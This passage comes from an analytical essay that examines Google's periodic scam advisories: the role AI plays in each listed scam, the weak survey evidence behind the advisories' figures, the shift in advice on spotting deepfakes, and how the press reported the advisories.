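Besides convening experts, Google publishes scam advisories describing what its own analysts see on its products. Google told The Hacker News (2024) that it planned to publish one every six months, and it has roughly done so, in November 2024, May 2025, November 2025 and June 2026. Richardson signed the first and third.

She had already co-written a post on the subject with Heather Adkins, a Google vice president for security engineering. *How to spot scams, and what to do if you encounter one* (Richardson and Adkins, 2024) gave tips on suspicious emails, calls, texts and websites. It is mostly about ordinary fraud but briefly mentions scammers' use of AI, so one could count it as an eighth signed text beside the seven on generative AI.

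### What an advisory contains

A typical entry has four parts. The one on job scams in the November 2025 advisory, Richardson (2025), in *Our latest fraud and scams advisory*, runs as follows:

- The trend: fraudsters copy companies' career pages, pose as recruiters and charge "registration" fees. Some pass off malware as interview software.
- The policy: Google bans ads that impersonate businesses or offer fake jobs.
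- The protection: Google Messages detects scam texts, Gmail filters phishing emails, and 2-Step Verification makes a stolen password less useful.
- The tip: a legitimate company never asks applicants to pay up front.

The November 2024 advisory in *A new way we're helping others track frauds and scams online* (Richardson, 2024) has less on protections than the one published a year later. Its entry on cryptocurrency fraud, for example, mentions Google's policies but no product feature. In the later advisory, every entry includes at least one feature or reporting tool, and the entry on holiday scams describes extra protection for owners of Pixel 9 and later phones. The advisories therefore both warn the public and promote Google's products.

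### The part AI plays in each scam

The two advisories Richardson signed cover eleven scam trends. In some, scammers use AI to deceive people, and in one, AI is what attracts the victims. In most of the others, Richardson did not mention scammers using AI.

| Part AI plays | November 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scammer's tool | Impersonating public figures; exploiting major events; cryptocurrency schemes (implied) | Fraud recovery scams (sometimes) |
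| Bait | None | Fake AI products |
| None mentioned | Cloned apps and web pages; cloaking | Job scams; extortion by bad reviews; malicious VPN apps; holiday scams |

The clearest case of AI as a tool is the deepfake, synthetic or altered media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Richardson described scammers using deepfakes of public figures to promote investments, fake giveaways and harmful apps. In the cryptocurrency entry, Richardson mentioned "hyper-realistic impersonation" in videos and images without naming AI, but probably meant AI.

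Richardson also wrote that AI lets scammers respond quickly to breaking news with more believable appeals. Her examples don't show this, though it is plausible, since a fake charity has to appear while people still want to donate. One example is the solar eclipse of April 2024, when scammers sold products they falsely claimed were linked to NASA. Astronomers predict eclipses years ahead, so scammers had time to prepare without AI. The other is fake disaster charities, but she doesn't establish that the people behind them used AI.

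Only one of the six entries in the November 2025 advisory, on fraud recovery scams, describes AI as a scammer's tool. In these scams, criminals approach people who have already lost money and offer to get it back for a fee, sometimes using generative AI to make their websites and documents more convincing. The introduction claims more broadly that scammers are "increasingly misusing AI tools" to expand and improve their schemes, but one entry is weak support for that claim. The lists also can't show that scammers' use of AI fell between 2024 and 2025, because Google picks recent and seasonal trends, and deepfakes may no longer have been new.

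Fake AI products target people who want to use AI. Criminals offer "free" or "exclusive" access to a popular service, but deliver malware, a page that steals passwords or an app with exorbitant fees. Filters on Gemini's prompts and replies can't prevent this, since the scam may not involve a working model. The useful defences are the ones for any fake software, such as app store rules and browser warnings. It is also an old trick. In May 2025, *Our latest fraud and scams advisory* (Courington, 2025) described criminals using ads to spread malware among people looking for free copies of popular software. Google gave readers almost the same advice about free offers both times.

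Extortionists don't need AI to flood a business's Google Maps profile with one-star reviews and demand money to stop. A language model could write the reviews, but Richardson did not say that extortionists use one.

In cloaking, scammers show a harmless page to Google's checkers and a fraudulent one to people who click through. This can defeat the detection work described above, because even an excellent classifier will pass the site if it checks only the harmless page. Google's *Our latest fraud and scams advisory*, from June 2026, describes a similar method in app stores, where scammers submit a harmless app for review and add the malware in a later update.

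All four advisories describe impersonation, with scammers posing as celebrities, delivery companies, toll operators, employers and the police. They mention scammers' use of AI much less consistently. Courington mentioned AI only as part of Google's defences. Her entries on parcel and toll scams still describe an efficient operation, in which criminals use ready-made phishing kits and send texts first to Europe, then to the American east coast and then to the west coast. Some recipients got demands for tolls in states with no toll roads.

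The June 2026 advisory's entry headed "AI cryptocurrency investments" covers fake token giveaways, fake mining software and tutorials with code that empties the victim's wallet, but AI appears only in the heading. The advisory also cites the November 2025 advisory for a rise in mobile extortion, but the November advisory did not cover this. Its extortion entry was about reviews, and its entry on malicious apps was about VPNs.

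### How good the evidence is

Neither signed advisory includes a count of cases from Google. Richardson wrote that job scams "are rising", but did not give the starting level, the period or the products affected. She also did not explain how analysts choose the trends. The advisories are believable descriptions of scam methods, since Google's staff see many scams and have little reason to invent a technique. But the advisories are poor evidence of how common each method is, or how much AI has added to it.

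Google keeps some relevant counts, such as the number of advertiser accounts it has suspended for impersonating public figures. The screenshots in Google's complaint against the Outsider Enterprise are much better evidence of criminals using AI than anything in the advisories.

The main figures in the November 2025 advisory come from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Global State of Scams* (2025), a survey of 46,000 people. Richardson cited its findings that 57 percent of adults had experienced a scam in the past year and that 23 percent had money stolen. Both figures cover scams of every kind, with or without AI. The 57 percent also includes failed attempts, since the survey report counts scams "whether successful or not for the scammer". A reader of the advisory could easily mistake that figure for the share of adults who fell for a scam.

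The alliance used an online panel in 42 markets, with quotas for age, gender and region but not for education. About half of the respondents had a university degree, well above the share in most of the countries surveyed. It's hard to know which way this biases the results, because people who spend more time online may encounter more scams and also recognise more of them.

The 23 percent in the survey Richardson cited looks too high. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Global State of Scams* (2026), with 58,900 respondents, found that only 9 percent had lost money. The two figures are not comparable, because the alliance had tightened its questions, as *Measuring What Matters* explains. It now asks in turn whether people encountered a scam, interacted with the scammer and lost money. It has them confirm large losses, and it removes contradictory answers and losses that exceed a household's annual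 income without a good explanation. The alliance calls the result "more conservative but more reliable". Better measurement may account for most of the difference, in which case the survey Richardson cited overstated the number of victims by a factor of two or more.

American figures support the same conclusion. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) found that 6 percent of Americans reported being personally scammed in 2025. The alliance's 2025 survey found that 24 percent of adults in the United States, Canada and Mexico had lost money to scams. The questions and populations differ, but probably not enough to explain a fourfold gap.

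Estimates of total losses are even less settled. Courington cited the alliance's figure of $1 trillion stolen worldwide in 12 months. The alliance's 2025 report put the annual total at $442 billion, and Google's June 2026 advisory cited an estimate from the exchange operator Nasdaq of nearly $580 billion for 2025. The figures more likely differ because methods changed than because fraud halved and then grew again.

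Richardson did not mention Google's connection to the survey. Google became a foundation member of the Global Anti-Scam Alliance in March 2024, and one of its trust and safety directors joined the alliance's advisory board. The alliance's partner for the 2025 survey was Feedzai, which sells fraud prevention to banks. Organisations that fight scams have some interest in reporting large numbers, but the alliance chose a stricter method that produced a much smaller figure, which is a reason to trust the newer one.

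### Whether people can spot a deepfake by its face

In November 2024 Richardson told readers to look out for "unnatural expressions" or strange promotions from public figures. She explained that faces in deepfakes often don't look entirely natural, which can be a first sign that the content is synthetic.

The advice to look for odd facial expressions was weak even then, because it works only on bad fakes. Richardson described the impersonations as "sometimes-convincing" in one entry and "hyper-realistic" in the next. An odd expression is a fair reason for suspicion, but someone who has learned to check for one may trust a good deepfake more because its expressions look natural. Scammers can also discard their worst attempts before anyone sees them.

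Google's more recent advice doesn't mention faces. In *6 tips to stay safe online and spot modern advertising scams*, published in December 2026, Courington (2026) told readers to be careful when a famous person in an ad creates false urgency, asks for payment up front or promises huge payouts, and to check the person's verified social media profiles or the company's main website if the offer seems too good to be true. This advice is better because it works even if the video is perfect. It also keeps the sounder half of the 2024 tip, the warning about strange promotions. The change is consistent with deepfakes having improved, but it could just reflect a different writer.

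Even the new tip has a gap. Richardson's November 2025 advisory mentions criminals promoting scams through hijacked social media accounts, and a hijacked account may well be verified. The company's website is the safer check, as long as people type the address themselves.

Google's advice on written scams has the same problem as its advice on faces. Richardson and Adkins told readers in 2024 that many scam emails still contained misspellings and poor grammar, but acknowledged that AI was making polished messages easier to produce. Courington repeated the advice for texts in May 2025. Later that year the Global Anti-Scam Alliance listed checking for spelling and grammar errors among the less effective precautions, although 27 percent of adults relied on it. By May 2026 two of Google Cloud's security staff, Kaganovich and Stone (2026), were writing that "the era of the clumsy scam is dead"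 and that people could no longer rely on broken syntax or suspicious links.

### What the press made of the posts

The advisories drew the most coverage, and most of it relayed Google's list. Android Authority's *Google says these are the top 5 online threats targeting you* (2024) presented "five recent scam trends" as a ranking, although Google had not ranked them. TechRadar's *These are the most damaging scams around, according to Google* went further by calling them the most damaging, although the advisory has no figures on damage. TechRadar usefully explained that some advertisers have legitimate reasons for cloaking, such as hiding their strategies from competitors. It also described scammers using AI to overwhelm people with huge amounts of fake charity content, which is not in Richardson's text.

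The Verge ran a short item, reproduced in The Verge Today's *Google will now issue frequent scam advisories* (2024). It reported that Google had published two posts, one on the trends and one with policy recommendations for governments and the technology industry.

The Hacker News did more reporting than the others. It got the six-month schedule from Google and connected the advisory to a United Nations report on organised crime in Southeast Asia, which called generative AI and similar technology a "powerful force multiplier" for fraud. The UN report independently supports Richardson's view of AI, though this is an assessment, not a measurement.

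Alger (2024) quoted four outside security and privacy advocates in Security Magazine's *Google launches a regular scams and fraud advisory*. Paul Bischoff of Comparitech said fake websites were "nothing new" but highlighted the copying of employee login pages, which most coverage passed over. Criminals who get into a company's network that way can steal data or plant ransomware, which Bischoff said pays much better than cheating individuals. James McQuiggan of KnowBe4 thought traditional security controls would have trouble stopping well-made cloaking. These comments help with interpretation, but none of the four had checked whether the trends were growing.

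Press coverage also linked cloaking to AI, although Richardson's entry on cloaking does not mention AI. Three days after the advisory appeared, Forbes ran an article whose headline, as listed by Best of AI, was *Google Issues New Security Cloaking Warning As Attackers Use AI In Attacks* (2024). The headline is defensible, since other entries in the advisory do involve AI, but a reader would naturally connect the AI attacks with cloaking. Information Security Buzz later wrote that Google's Trust and Safety team had flagged "the rise of AI cloaking in late 2024". Criminals may well use AI for cloaking now, but Richardson had not reported that they did.

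Coverage of the November 2025 advisory emphasized AI more than the advisory did. Android Central's *Google flags new wave of online scams fueled by AI fakes* said that fraudsters were using generative tools to make fake job posts look real, but the advisory's entry on job scams doesn't mention AI. Android Central may have applied the introduction's general claim about AI to each scam, an easy mistake given the introduction's wording.

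BestMediaInfo's *Google warned of rising scams a day before the Meta ‘scam ads’* discusses the advisory alongside a Reuters report published the next day. Reuters described internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10 percent of its 2024 revenue, roughly $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". BestMediaInfo did not test Google's claims, but the comparison raises the question of how much Google, which also sells ads, earns from scam ads before it removes them. Neither of Richardson's advisories gives that figure.

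*This Is Google's Efforts To Build Responsible AI*, from the Indonesian outlet VOI, omitted the main caveat in Richardson's Paris keynote. It reported that Google could use LLMs to build and train models "in a matter of days", but Richardson had presented this as the aim of prototypes that Google was still testing.

AI Magazine (2026) wrote favorably about the 2026 progress report, calling it a detailed account and its emphasis on constant revision "particularly striking". Digital Watch's *Google outlines progress in responsible AI development* briefly summarized the report. Both articles relayed Google's description of its oversight without assessing how well it worked.

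The French outlet Electron Libre was more critical. Szczepanski (2026), in *Gemini*, described the report as aimed largely at reassuring users and policymakers. She contrasted its procedures with the constitution that Anthropic had published for its Claude models a few weeks earlier. Google's report is mainly about what its staff do to check a model, while Anthropic's constitution sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from the model itself.

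Szczepanski also noticed that neither company took an explicit position on copyright. The indemnity in Google's 2023 guardrails post settles who bears the legal risk, but not whether Google should train its models on copyrighted work without permission.
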